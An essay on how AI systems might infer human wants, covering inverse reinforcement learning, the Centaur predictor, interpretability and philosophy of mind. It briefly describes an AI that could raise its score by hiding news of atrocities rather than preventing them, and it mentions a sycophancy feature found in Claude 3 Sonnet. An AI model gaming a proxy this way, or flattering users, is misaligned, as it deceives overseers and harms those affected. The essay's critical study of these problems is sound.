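People want many things that their behaviour has never had a chance to show. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, says he is sure that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, although he has never met the cousin. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably wants, such as staying healthy. In his view, people want most things for the sake of something else, so a program could infer wants from other wants as well as from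 behaviour.

He gives a formula for the value V of an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ).

Here r(o) is how much the person wants o for itself. Impact(o, xᵢ) is how much o changes the expected value of another outcome xᵢ, given the person's beliefs. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −10 and avoiding it at 0. If she thinks a vaccination cuts her risk from 20 per cent to 8, her expected loss falls from 2 points to 0.8, so being vaccinated is worth 1.2 to her even if she doesn't want it for itself.

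De Font-Reaulx argues that IRL leaves out this structure. If Miriam gets vaccinated, IRL might assign a reward to being vaccinated, and it could not then infer that she wants to avoid the flu. With the formula, a program could work out her attitude to a new drug, or to a catastrophe that has never happened, from how it would affect what she already cares about.

This could add a lot to a partial account of someone's wants, but only if that account is correct. Inferring wants from behaviour is still uncertain, since Miriam may have been vaccinated only because her employer required it. The formula also fits Ana's mornings whether r(bed) is large or she values the run more and fails to act on it.

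De Font-Reaulx leaves open what to do when a want depends on a false belief. He imagines someone who smokes only because they think it is harmless. The formula can show that the person would stop wanting to smoke if they knew it was harmful, but it doesn't determine whether a system should help them get cigarettes today.

### Labelling examples of wanting

A commenter on Armstrong's post *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* proposed a different way around the impossibility theorem. Engineers would first train a model to predict people, without labelling anything inside it, and then give it many examples marked "This is human motivation". The model would form a loose concept of what the examples have in common. The commenter compared this to a new factory worker who hears a colleague use an odd word for a fault in a machine. After seeing the fault a few times a day, the worker knows more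 or less what the word means, though some cases remain unclear.

This proposal is hard to dismiss. Theorem 1 applies to an observer who has only a person's behaviour, and labels are an additional kind of evidence. The model also doesn't have to divide Ana into a planner and a reward function, a description that the commenter thought didn't fit people anyway. Children learn the word "chair" even though no set of examples logically determines what else counts as one. A present-day language model has an advantage over a child because it has processed an enormous number of sentences in which people describe what somebody wants. A few labels might be enough to pick out a concept that it already uses. With more labels, the result depends less on how the program generalises. The commenter noted that, in the limit, the program could look up each answer.

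A complete table of answers, however, would have an entry for Ana at six in the morning, and somebody would have had to write it. Each label is a small assumption about what counts as a want or a mistake. Armstrong calls assumptions of this kind *normative*, and observation alone can't supply them. We can still use labels, since Armstrong's theorem shows only that some such assumption is necessary, but they don't come from the same source as the predictions.

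It is harder to predict how a learned concept will apply to cases that nobody has labelled. Suppose people label 10,000 scenes in which someone says what they want and then goes and gets it. A model could learn that a want is what a person would say they want, or that it is what a person pursues when nothing stands in the way. Both concepts fit all 10,000 labels, but the first implies that Ana wants to run and the second that she wants to sleep. More scenes of the same kind would still fit both concepts. To separate them, people would have to label scenes like Ana's, which would require them to agree first on what the person in each scene wants.

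Concepts can also fail in situations that no labeller foresaw. Armstrong calls this model splintering, and described it to Filan (2022), in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, as the breakdown of the features or concepts on which someone has built a goal. His example from physics is the ether, which physicists once thought carried light and later dropped from their theories. "Healthy" could splinter if medicine could turn people into cyborgs, as in Steiner's example.

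### Do people agree enough about one another?

In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". He says people usually agree on whether someone is angry, and that being drunk makes a person less rational. He thinks they agree because they interpret one another using much the same normative assumptions. If so, we could extract those assumptions from people and apply them to anyone, without having to justify them from first principles. He even regards the assumptions as part of the definition of human values, so without them there would be nothing to learn about Ana's wants.

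A commenter objected that the way people infer each other's wants is no easier to identify than the wants themselves. If Ana's friend says that Ana wants to run, that is only more behaviour to interpret. The friend may be reporting a belief, being polite, or making a mistake. Armstrong conceded that extracting the assumptions is no easier, but he didn't think the problem was insoluble. His solution depends on looking at how people represent situations in their heads, as well as at what they do.

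Another objection was that observers can be wrong. Someone may think that Ana wants to run, then change their mind after hearing more about her and thinking it over. A system that copied their first judgement would copy the mistake. In *Dehumanisation errors*, Armstrong defines an error in reading someone as a departure from a rough "universal human theory of mind", which means that a mistake everybody shared would not count as an error. He thinks people's theories of mind broadly agree, but grants that they don't match perfectly, so some uncertainty will always remain.

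The experiments in this section support the claim about broad strokes. People can tell where a dot is going and which gem a player is after. However, Baker and colleagues compared their models with average ratings, which hide disagreement between individuals, and they recruited all their participants through a single American university. People agree less on whether an act expresses a want or a lapse. When Evans and colleagues asked people about the doughnut shop and the vegetarian café, for example, they were almost evenly split.

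Experts disagree as well. Shah offered Filan the example of someone who eats cake because of a short-term bias, although on reflection they would rather be healthy. Filan objected that a person can care about living long and also eat some cake, and that such examples always seem to assume that eating cake is never a good idea. Shah agreed that one shouldn't infer too much from someone eating a slice of cake.

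Agreement could therefore serve as useful data for many easy cases. It would rule out accounts on which people want the opposite of everything they do, because hardly anyone believes such accounts. Ana's friends are divided, so their views could not give a system a single answer, but the system could record the division and treat both answers as possible.

### Does the choice only move back a step?

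A program that learns a model class needs a wider class to search and a rule for preferring some members to others. Shah and colleagues chose a network, a preference for simple planners, and either some known rewards or an optimal starting point. Baker and colleagues chose the kinds of goals a dot could have, and in the labelling proposal people choose the labels. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers observers who know something about the true rewards in advance, or know which rewards their program is unlikely to produce. Such knowledge changes little in the paper's analysis of what behaviour leaves open.

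Moving the choice back can still make the choice easier. The single assumption that people plan in much the same way on similar tasks covers millions of people, and researchers can test it on tasks where nobody disputes what the person wants. Giving every person a separate comfort bonus for every temptation would require far more assumptions, with fewer chances to check them.

Statisticians often learn their starting assumptions from data in this way. The choice of the wider class matters less as data accumulate, provided its members predict different things. A program that watched thousands of people could learn how often they set alarms and ignore them, how they respond to money, and which of them later say they regret staying in bed. It would then have a much better model of Ana. But her two friends' accounts of her can be made to predict the same things, so the data would still favour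 neither.

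## Does looking inside the model show where the wants are?

Ana's friends disagree about something they can't see, so a natural suggestion is to look inside her head, or inside a good model of her. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't determine a person's wants by watching their policy, but two mechanisms with the same policy may work differently inside.

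### Four ways to play one hand

In Armstrong's *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She almost certainly has better cards, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice may want to win his money, or she may want to lose because she hopes to take Bob home and thinks he will be more receptive if he wins. If she calls, which means matching his bet instead of folding, she could want the money and expect to win, or want Bob and expect to lose.

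In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong wrote a short program for Alice. It estimates her chance of winning as

P = a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₂.

Here h₁ measures her cards against a random hand, h₂ estimates her chances from Bob's behaviour, and a is the weight on h₁. One version of the program calls if P is above 0.55 and otherwise folds. Another calls if P is below 0.55. Suppose h₁ is 0.95 and h₂ is only 0.2, because Bob looks very confident.

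| Calls if P is | a | P | Action | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.55 | 1 | 0.95 | Call | Wants money, expects to win |
| Below 0.55 | 0 | 0.2 | Call | Wants Bob, expects to lose |
| Above 0.55 | 0 | 0.2 | Fold | Wants money, expects to lose |
| Below 0.55 | 1 | 0.95 | Fold | Wants Bob, expects to win |

Reading the code shows which of two programs Alice is running, even when seeing her call does not. Armstrong warns that this conclusion depends on the names he gave to the parts. The code shows only that h₂ changes with Bob's manner. If Alice takes Bob for a bluffer, his confidence means he has bad cards, and the low number could be *his* chance of winning. If she were running the program in the third row, she would then fold because she expected to win, and so she would be trying to lose.

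Seeing more of the mechanism could settle what h₂ stands for. Suppose that when Bob behaves in a certain way and then reveals good cards, the program lowers h₂ for that behaviour, and when he reveals bad cards, it raises h₂. Suppose h₂ also goes up when Alice's cards are better. We could then reasonably call h₂ an estimate of Alice's chances of winning. Armstrong thinks that if an agent's internal workings are detailed enough and relate well to the real world, only a few interpretations of them make sense.

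He tests this on a harder case from Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to a word on the table. Bob says "Aquatic" and means "Dolphin". Alice's model of Bob's associations leads her to guess "New York", which is on the coast, and each new clue makes the model worse. Taken alone, this model could just as well be a mechanism for losing the game. But if it belongs to a larger model of Bob that Alice uses whenever she sees or thinks about him, we could say that she is trying to understand Bob and failing.

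These tests work best for beliefs, because we can check an estimate against Bob's cards but can't use them to check whether "above" was the wrong comparison. To find Alice's want, we first identify the parts of the program that track facts, then see which way the program uses them. We can do this because Armstrong wrote the program so that those parts are separate from the way it uses them.

Looking inside Ana could settle some questions that her behaviour leaves open, such as whether she sets the alarm because she enjoys setting it or for the sake of the morning. Only the second reason requires her to forecast the morning when she decides in the evening. But suppose a scan at six found one signal that tracked how good a run would be and pushed her to go, and a stronger signal that tracked the warmth of the bed. Her two friends would agree on everything in the scan, but one would call the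 stronger signal a comfort bonus and the other would call it her wish to sleep.

### When a fragment counts as a want

Armstrong's solution to this problem is to look for the judgements people make about themselves and one another. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, he calls these *model fragments*, because people rarely have a complete model of anyone. They think "she's angry" or "I'm irrational around them", use the thought for a moment, and drop it. A fragment can be about wants, about rationality, or about which of two outcomes is better. If Ana wakes up again at eight and thinks "I was weak this morning", she is using a fragment in which her urge to stay in bed counts as a lapse.

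Scientists might one day read such fragments directly from the brain. They could also look for regret and surprise, which suggest that events differed from what the person's model predicted, or they could trust what people say in certain circumstances. Only reading the brain can distinguish two people who always behave identically, because the other methods rely on behaviour. Somebody also has to decide which behaviour shows regret or honesty, and Armstrong expects us to use our own experience for this. We would sooner believe a sober, relaxed person confiding in an impersonal computer than a worker with an insecure job speaking in front of the whole office.

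We need several assumptions to get from a fragment to a want. We have to identify the brain activity as a judgement about Ana rather than, for example, a memory of something her mother used to say. We also have to let her judgements decide what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong does by definition. And we need a rule for conflicts, since at six she may sincerely think running was a silly idea. Armstrong notes that fragments often contradict one another, but leaves that problem for later. He called these posts very preliminary and hoped better work would soon replace them.

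### A model trained on ten million choices

The poker program is a few lines long, and its author labelled every part. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents Centaur, the best-known example of a large predictor without labels. The team started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments that they had transcribed into ordinary text. The collection contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. They kept the original model's numbers fixed, added 0.15 per cent as many new ones, and adjusted the new ones for about five days to make the recorded choices more probable.

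The team tested Centaur on people whose data had not been used to train it. Its average error, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's actual choice, was 0.44. The error was 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models psychologists designed for particular experiments. These errors correspond to typical probabilities of about 64, 56 and 57 per cent. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments compared. It also did better in an experiment with a new cover story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships, and in one with three options, when similar experiments in its training data had two.

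Centaur is far from forecasting everything a person does, but it covers a lot for one model, and even its critics accept that it predicts well. Its success is little evidence about where wants are in the model, partly because of how the experiments are set up. In a typical one, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines, and the instructions tell them to aim for as many points as possible. Centaur's input includes those instructions, so the experimenter has already supplied what the person is supposed to want.

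When the instructions leave room for taste, it is again unclear whether a choice reflects a preference or a mistake. In another of the paper's examples, a person takes 3 points for certain over an 80 per cent chance of 4 points, although the gamble is worth 3.2 points on average. The person may like certainty or may have misjudged the odds, and both explanations predict the same choice.

### What researchers have found inside Centaur

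Binz and colleagues looked at Centaur's internals, though not for wants. They used brain scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in the *two-step task*, where a first choice, such as which spaceship to take, affects which options come next. They recorded Centaur's internal activity as it processed the same choices, then tested how well it predicted activity in each region of the brain. Centaur's activity was a better predictor than Llama's at every layer they tested. In a second test, with scans of five people reading sentences, the advantage was tiny and reached statistical significance only when the team pooled the layers.

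Training on choices alone made Centaur's internal activity a better guide to brain activity. But nobody has labelled the wants in Centaur or in the brain scans, and matching the two doesn't label them. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, also doubt that the match shows a shared mechanism. The match could arise because the model and the people were dealing with similar tasks and descriptions. They report high alignment with brain activity in models that had no training on the task. On the two-step task, other language models given only a description of its structure fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

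Da Pelo and colleagues use the term *ascription fallacy* for explaining a machine's output by the theory that explains similar output in people. This matters when looking for Ana's wants in a predictor. Even if researchers found a part of the predictor that worked exactly like a want, they would have learned how the predictor forecasts what Ana does in the morning, but her behaviour might come about in another way.

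*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition", meaning one that proposes no mental mechanism. It compares Centaur with older theories of the mind that rule some behaviour out. For example, no serious theory allows memories of events to become easier to recall as time passes, but a system like Centaur could be trained to reproduce that pattern. This objection resembles the one about planners. If a class of models can fit any behaviour, a good fit is little evidence of what produced it.

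Other critics question how human Centaur's behaviour is. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish predicting a person's next choice from making a whole series of choices without a person to follow. They used two slot machines, one paying out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20, and swapped the odds after 50 rounds. Centaur was better than Llama at predicting the choices of a simulated learner. But when it played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the machine that used to pay out more until the end.

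A predictor that sees someone's earlier choices can do fairly well by forecasting that they will repeat them, even if it contains no information about why they made them. Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur by itself, in a different slot-machine task, and found that it earned about as much as people did (54.12 points compared with 52.78) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues used the same task and found that Centaur differed from people in how its choices changed with the number of rounds left, which is compatible with the earlier finding. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found other differences, in short-term memory and reaction times, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

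The clearest attempt to get an explanation out of Centaur used its predictions without examining its internal workings. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes an experiment in which people compared two products using ratings from four experts. A separate language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people chose the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert's rating to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formal model, which scored 181.7 on a measure of misfit, compared with Centaur's 72.5. They then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted well and found that people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies reduced the misfit to 71.7.

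The result is a readable model that fits the data as well as Centaur does. Its form came from DeepSeek-R1 and the researchers, who used Centaur to find where their version fell short. The readable model explains how people decide which product is better, but it is built on the assumption that they want the better one.

### Finding the run that Ana wants

Even if we found the part of a predictor that stood for Ana's wanting something, we would still have to find what she wants. Steiner's example is a person who wants to eat a strawberry. Engineers might train an AI system to model the world as accurately as possible, then add a rule that a certain object in the model is a person with desires. The model might describe the strawberry by its chemistry and eating by the movement of muscles. But what the person wants makes sense only in a more human description, where a strawberry is something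 you can pick up and enjoy.

In *The AI is the model*, Steiner describes this as "abstraction is contagious". If we describe him as wanting to go to the gym, we also need a human-level idea of "go" and of "gym". He compares this to a tick's world, which is mostly things to climb on and warm animals with a certain smell. A person also has such a world, and their wants are about the things in it. This gave Steiner another reason to doubt that a model has a separate part that is "the values". Writing the values as a score for every possible history of the world would take an impossibly large table, and any shorter version would have to refer to the model of the person's world.

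The first problem in Ana's case is what counts as a "run". A predictor might track her heart rate and her position on a map, but those don't determine whether half an hour on a treadmill would count, or a run that she was too tired to remember. The predictor could forecast every morning she has ever had perfectly without settling either question.

This worry is weaker for a predictor built on a language model, which has learned from people's descriptions of running, gyms and strawberries. There is also a more general argument that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. But even if a predictor has the right concept of a run, something still has to link that concept to Ana's want.

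John Wentworth, another researcher on AI alignment, gave the general problem its best-known statement in 2020. In *The Pointers Problem*, he assumes that a person is an ideal reasoner who chooses actions to maximise

E[u(X)],

the expected value of a utility function u, which scores how good things are. X stands for everything in the person's picture of the world. Most of it is *latent*, meaning that the person infers it and never observes it directly. Nobody sees another person's happiness, only a smile. What we care about is the happiness, and the smile might be a grimace.

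Wentworth's main example is an AI system that learns what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds. Some of these worlds contain a genocide in a distant country, which the pictures reveal only if they include news reports of mass graves. The person ranks the worlds with visible graves low. They rank the others about equally because they can't tell which of them contain an unreported genocide. A score that depends only on whether graves appear in the pictures fits all of these rankings, and stopping the reports would raise that score as much as stopping the killing.

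The mistake here is to treat the person's estimate of how good a world is as what they care about. Asking them to rank the system's actions instead of pictures helps only if they can foresee the actions' effects and have the concepts to describe them. Someone from the Middle Ages, for example, could hardly have ranked plans that involved genetic engineering.

Fixing the planner doesn't solve this problem, since it arises even for Wentworth's ideal reasoner, which has no biases. Its choices depend only on what it expects, and only on things it can affect. Someone may care whether a stranger on another continent is happy, but if none of their choices can affect the stranger, their behaviour can't show how much they care.

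Some wants may be about things that don't exist. If a person wants the ghosts in their house to be happy, no part of an accurate world model will correspond to the ghosts. Wentworth thinks trees are different, because they form a pattern that even an alien could find useful for prediction. A commenter on his post argued that we shouldn't impose one general method of translation from outside, because how to handle a missing object also depends on what the person wants. People often discover that something they valued doesn't exist, and they have views about what to do next. The system would have to learn those views too, so we would again have to decide which of the person's judgements to trust.

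### A plan for finding goals in a world model

In a 2022 research programme, participants working under Wentworth tried to design a system that would find a person's goals inside a predictor. *Finding Goals in the World Model* describes a hypothetical powerful AI that keeps its model of the world separate from its search for good actions. The person it serves is called the operator.

| Step | What it does | What the designers fix in advance |
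|---|---|---|
| World model | Learns to predict observations, using latent states of its own | Nothing about wants |
| "Agentometer" and operator recognition | Estimate the operator's policy from the world model | What makes something an agent, and how to recognise the operator |
| "Utiliscope" | Turns that policy into probabilities for different utility functions | That wants are scores for sequences of latent states, that simpler scores are likelier, and that people are fairly good at getting what they want |
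| Action selector | Searches for actions whose predicted results score highly | That the system should maximise the score |

The world model can represent people in any form, but by the third step the designers have chosen a utility function as the form of the answer, though they don't claim that people have one in their heads. They measure a person's intelligence relative to a given utility function by how rarely a randomly chosen policy would do better at it. A utility function is then more probable if it is simple and if the person counts as intelligent relative to it.

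We can try this on the simplified Ana, who always sets her alarm and always goes back to sleep. Of the four possible routines, one would serve her better than her own if she wants to run, namely setting the alarm and then running, but none would if she wants to sleep. The assumption of intelligence therefore favours sleep. However, the method would consider her whole life, and a simple want, such as good health, might explain so many of her other choices that it outweighed her failures to get up at six. The designers expect people's lapses to show up as lower intelligence rather than as strange exceptions in the utility function. They would decide how heavily to weigh simplicity against intelligence by trying the method on simpler test agents.

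The designers don't know, even in principle, how to find all the separate computations in a neural network's world model. They say the search might turn up chess programs, evolution or thermostat-like devices that look more intelligent than people and have simpler goals. People may also fit the assumed form badly, in which case the method would return a simple utility function whose best outcome the operator would reject. The designers think it more likely that people fit well enough, but they call this an empirical question and had tested only a very small example. The pointers problem also remains, because the scores apply to the world model's latent states, which may not match anything the operator thinks about.

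A commenter asked why anyone would need so much mathematics once they had a device that could detect preferences. The commenter suggested watching which set of preferences became active while the AI was talking to the operator, and picking that set. This might well solve the problem of recognising the operator, but the device would still need a definition of a preference.

### Features with human names

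Researchers have made more progress on finding concepts in trained networks than this proposal assumed. A common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of *features*, only a few of which are active at any time. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses the best-known result. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported finding millions of concepts in their model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active when the model was being sycophantic.

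A feature for the concept of running could be active when Ana wants to run, when she dreads it, and when she reads about somebody else's marathon. To represent her want, a model has to combine the idea of Ana running with an attitude towards it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* says that some features may stand for whole propositions, and that a language model could learn to sort features into concepts, propositions and attitudes. It presents this as a possible step towards recording a system's thoughts, not as something researchers can already do. Binz and colleagues likewise mention sparse autoencoders as a promising way to study Centaur in future.

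A sparse autoencoder finds features without anyone specifying them in advance, which seems to avoid the need to choose a form, but it doesn't name the features it finds. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critique of the method, describes how Anthropic named them. A second language model reads passages of text in which a feature is active, writes a short description of the feature, and uses that description to predict how active the feature will be in other passages. The feature's interpretability score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity.

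This test can expose a bad description, because it will predict badly, but it can't distinguish between two descriptions that make the same predictions. Suppose a model of Ana has a feature that becomes active whenever she is lying in a warm bed and the alarm goes off. "Wants to stay in bed" and "is tempted to stay in bed" would get the same score. The language model that writes the label has learned from people how to use both phrases, and whichever it picks will reflect somebody's view of what a want is.

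Researchers can also change a feature's activity and see how the model's output changes. If turning this one down made the model forecast a run every morning, they would know the feature had been making it forecast that Ana would stay in bed, but both of her friends could have predicted that.

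## Is there a fact about what a person wants for a model to contain?

Perhaps one of Ana's friends is right about her and nobody has found the evidence yet. Or perhaps there is nothing more to find, because "she wants to run" and "she wants to sleep" are both useful descriptions of the same woman. Dennett, the philosopher who named the intentional stance, took a position between these two, holding that people's wants are real but that in some cases there is no fact about which of two wants a person has.

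### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of physics to whatever the thing is made of. From the *design stance*, we assume it will work as designed, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, then predict that it will do what would serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

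Dennett lists people's basic wants as survival, food, comfort, procreation, entertainment and the absence of pain. We then add whatever a person thinks is good for them or will get them something else they want. We need a special story before we credit anyone with a bizarre or harmful want. We start by assuming the person is perfectly rational, and lower our estimate as their behaviour requires.

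Dennett claimed that a thing really has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour by attributing them to it. One objection is that this test counts too many things as having them. A lectern, for example, stays where it would stay if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there. Dennett replied that we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to match, so they don't help us predict anything. Ana's greedy decomposition has the same fault, because we wrote its rewards by copying down what she does.

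The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. Martians who were good enough at physics could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords from the particles involved. They would have no use for the intentional stance, so it might seem that we have wants only from the point of view of observers who can't make such predictions. Dennett answered that the Martians would miss a pattern that is really there. The broker could have ordered the same 500 shares of General Motors with countless other movements and sounds, and the market would have responded in the same way, but the Martians wouldn't see what all those movements have in common.

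### Two patterns in the same behaviour

According to Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. Suppose we want to send someone a picture made of 900 black and white dots. We can always list the dots one by one, but if they form black and white stripes with a few stray dots, it is shorter to describe the stripes and list the exceptions. If we don't care about the stray dots, we can say only that the picture shows stripes with some noise.

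Dennett allows a real pattern to contain noise, so wanting to run could be a real pattern in Ana's life even if the shortest exact description of her policy doesn't include it. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simplicity doesn't rule this out, because it concerned exact descriptions.

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by a simple rule. If two of a square's eight neighbours are on, the square stays as it is. If three are on, it comes on, and with any other number it goes off. Someone could in principle build a chess computer out of these squares. To predict its next move from the rule, we would have to follow a few trillion squares through a few hundred thousand steps. If we realise that it is playing chess, we can look for a good move and predict that it will make it. We might sometimes be wrong, but we save a great deal of work,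 much as we do when we predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at them.

The same behaviour can contain more than one pattern. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who have different accounts of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Both predict her behaviour well. When they disagree, whether about what she will order for dinner or about something much more serious, each is sometimes right, and neither can improve his account by studying his mistakes. Dennett concludes that the two patterns are equally real, that no deeper fact makes one of them the true account of Ella, and that the choice between them depends on what the observer needs.

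Ana's friends give accounts that lead to the same predictions, unlike Brown and Jones. Dennett mentions a case like the friends' in a footnote. Two people agree exactly about what a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running, and so about which of its actions are errors. He says the question of which program it is really running has no answer.

In *True Believers*, Dennett called radically different but equally good interpretations of a human being "practically negligible". He cited a comparison with codes by the computer scientist John McCarthy, in which a longer coded message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions. But Dennett said there may be no fact about exactly what a person believes and wants when they seem to deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs. Someone who sets an alarm every evening and usually ignores it in the morning could be such a case.

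### Steiner's thermostat

Steiner used a thermostat to argue that there is no single correct account of what a person wants. His thermostat has a temperature sensor, a dial and a switch for the furnace. We can predict its behaviour well by saying that it wants the house to be at the temperature on the dial. But if someone blocks the vents that lead upstairs, the thermostat does nothing about them, and behaves as if it wanted only the downstairs to be warm.

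We can repair the model by saying that the thermostat only wanted the downstairs to be warm. But if someone moved the sensor, we would have to repair the model again. Each repair makes the model work in more environments but makes it less a model of wanting. In the end, the thermostat "wants" to switch on a signal whenever one voltage is lower than another, and we might as well describe the circuit instead. Steiner thinks it is a mistake to ask which of these things the thermostat really wanted.

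Steiner argues that the same is true of people. In the environment where humans evolved, he would have behaved like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. If we add crisps to that environment, he eats the crisps, so we have to say he wants whatever tastes good. If we inject him with heroin, he behaves like someone who wants more heroin, and to predict that we need to know about his anatomy and chemistry. Steiner thinks the crisps took him outside the range in which the first model worked, rather than revealing what he had wanted from the start.

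He accepts that people want things in the everyday sense, in which attributing wants to them is a useful way to predict their behaviour. But he denies that there is one privileged way to get from a person's physical state to a list of what they want.

Dennett also discussed a thermostat, but his example supports the opposite conclusion. The basic device could just as easily control the water level in a tank, so there is little reason to say its states are about heat. Dennett imagined adding an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it about the cold, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel and check the weather stripping. The more senses and abilities we add, the harder it becomes to interpret the device as doing anything except keeping the house warm.

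A thermostat like that might detect that the upstairs was cold and unblock the vents. The model on which it wants the whole house warm would then pass Steiner's test. People are more like this device than like Steiner's, because they find other ways to get what they want when something blocks the first one. If Ana's usual path floods, she may run somewhere else, and if her window blows open at six, she will probably reach for another blanket. Both her interest in running and her interest in a warm bed can persist when circumstances change, so this kind of test doesn't show which should count when they conflict.

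### Karl and the principle of charity

Philosophers faced a similar problem before anyone hoped to build AI that learns what people want. In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the masses and charges of his particles, his whole history, and what would have happened in other circumstances. He asked how we could work out from these facts what Karl believes and wants, and what his words mean. We would know everything that happens inside Karl's head, whereas Christiano's solver had only a table of what a person would do.

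None of these facts is explicitly about desire, so Lewis adds principles for working out Karl's beliefs and desires from them. Under the *principle of charity*, we should credit Karl with the beliefs and desires that someone with his life history ought to have. Under the *rationalization principle*, we should choose beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis preferred to apply these principles first and interpret Karl's words afterwards.

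Together, the two principles serve the same purpose as a model class. Rationalization limits the planner, because Karl must mostly act for reasons, and charity limits what his reward function and beliefs can be. They exclude all of Ana's degenerate decompositions. If she wanted the opposite of everything she does, she would never have a good reason to act, and if she wanted nothing, she would have no reason to set the alarm. An ordinary upbringing also gives us no reason to expect that she wants to switch off an alarm clock for its own sake.

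The principles are less helpful for deciding what Ana wants at six in the morning. Someone with her history ought to want both health and comfort, and Dennett's list of basic wants includes both survival and comfort. If we say that she wants to run, we break the rationalization principle, because she then has no good reason to go back to sleep. If we say that she wants to sleep, we also break it, because she then has no good reason to set the alarm.

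Lewis accepted that there might be no single answer in cases like this, where nothing satisfies every principle and several compromises are equally good. But he didn't accept that two accounts could satisfy all the principles perfectly and still disagree about what Karl wants. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles. This position is consistent, but it means no example could convince him that two perfect accounts are both right.

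Lewis later changed the question slightly to include other beings of Karl's kind, calling his first version "unduly individualistic" in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983). If we study many people, we might find that a certain brain state usually leads them to pursue something. We could then call that state a desire in Ana too, even if it rarely gets her out of bed. But whatever state keeps her in bed would probably also count as a desire by this test.

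Stalnaker reports in *Lewis on Intentionality* that Lewis's 1974 paper began as a response to the philosopher Donald Davidson. Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) argues that an interpreter who doesn't know a speaker's language has to work out the speaker's meanings and beliefs at the same time. If a stranger looks out at the rain and says something, they may be saying that it is raining, or they may wrongly believe that it is sunny and be saying that. We choose the first interpretation because we assume that people are usually right about such things.

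Davidson agreed that several interpretations can fit the same person equally well, but this didn't worry him. He compared them to temperature scales, since 0 degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. Dennett thought this comparison was flawed because rival interpretations can disagree about something that matters, as Brown's and Jones's do. Ana's case supports Dennett. We could double all the numbers in her reward function and halve β to describe the same wants on a different scale, but changing the scale can't change whether she would rather run or sleep.

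### Predicting Kasparov

There are several reasons to think that the best way to describe people is the one that includes wants. A commenter on Steiner's post gave the example of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. We can be almost certain that he would beat a randomly chosen opponent, but to predict his moves we would have to be as good at chess as he is. If we assume that he wants to win and is very good at chess, we can predict the result without predicting his moves. With a model of the mechanisms in his brain, we would have to work out the moves first. So any observer with less computing power than Kasparov has a reason to think of him as wanting something.

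Someone could also predict the result from Kasparov's past record, as the commenter acknowledged. But his chess record would be less useful if he took up a new game, whereas we could still guess that he would try to win.

A better reply is that we can infer wants from outcomes only when people are good at getting what they want. Kasparov is skilled enough that we can ignore how he wins and look only at where he ends up. Ana reliably ends up asleep, so the same method would suggest that she wants to sleep. To conclude that she wants to run, we would have to count most of her mornings as failures, which we don't need to do to predict them. Chess also has rules that specify what a player is trying to achieve, and we have nothing comparable for Ana's mornings.

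### Reward in the brain

Another reason to expect a correct answer is that brains contain systems for evaluating things. Neuroscientists have long thought that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, learn which actions to repeat, aided by the chemical dopamine, which signals when something turns out better or worse than expected. One proposal identifies a person's values with *valence*, roughly how good or bad the brain rates something as being. On this view, valence is an input to Ana's decisions, and the preferences that economists infer are only regularities in the decisions that result. Finding out what she wants would then be a job for neuroscience and wouldn't require choosing a planner.

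The brain probably evaluates things in more than one way. A warm bed is rewarding in itself, whereas Ana may have picked up the idea of being a runner from other people and come to find it attractive because they admired it. One speculative theory holds that most of what we call human values are ideas like this, learned largely through language and only loosely connected to drives such as hunger. If this is right, measuring valence would give Ana's friends two signals, as the brain scan did, and they would still not agree on which one is the want.

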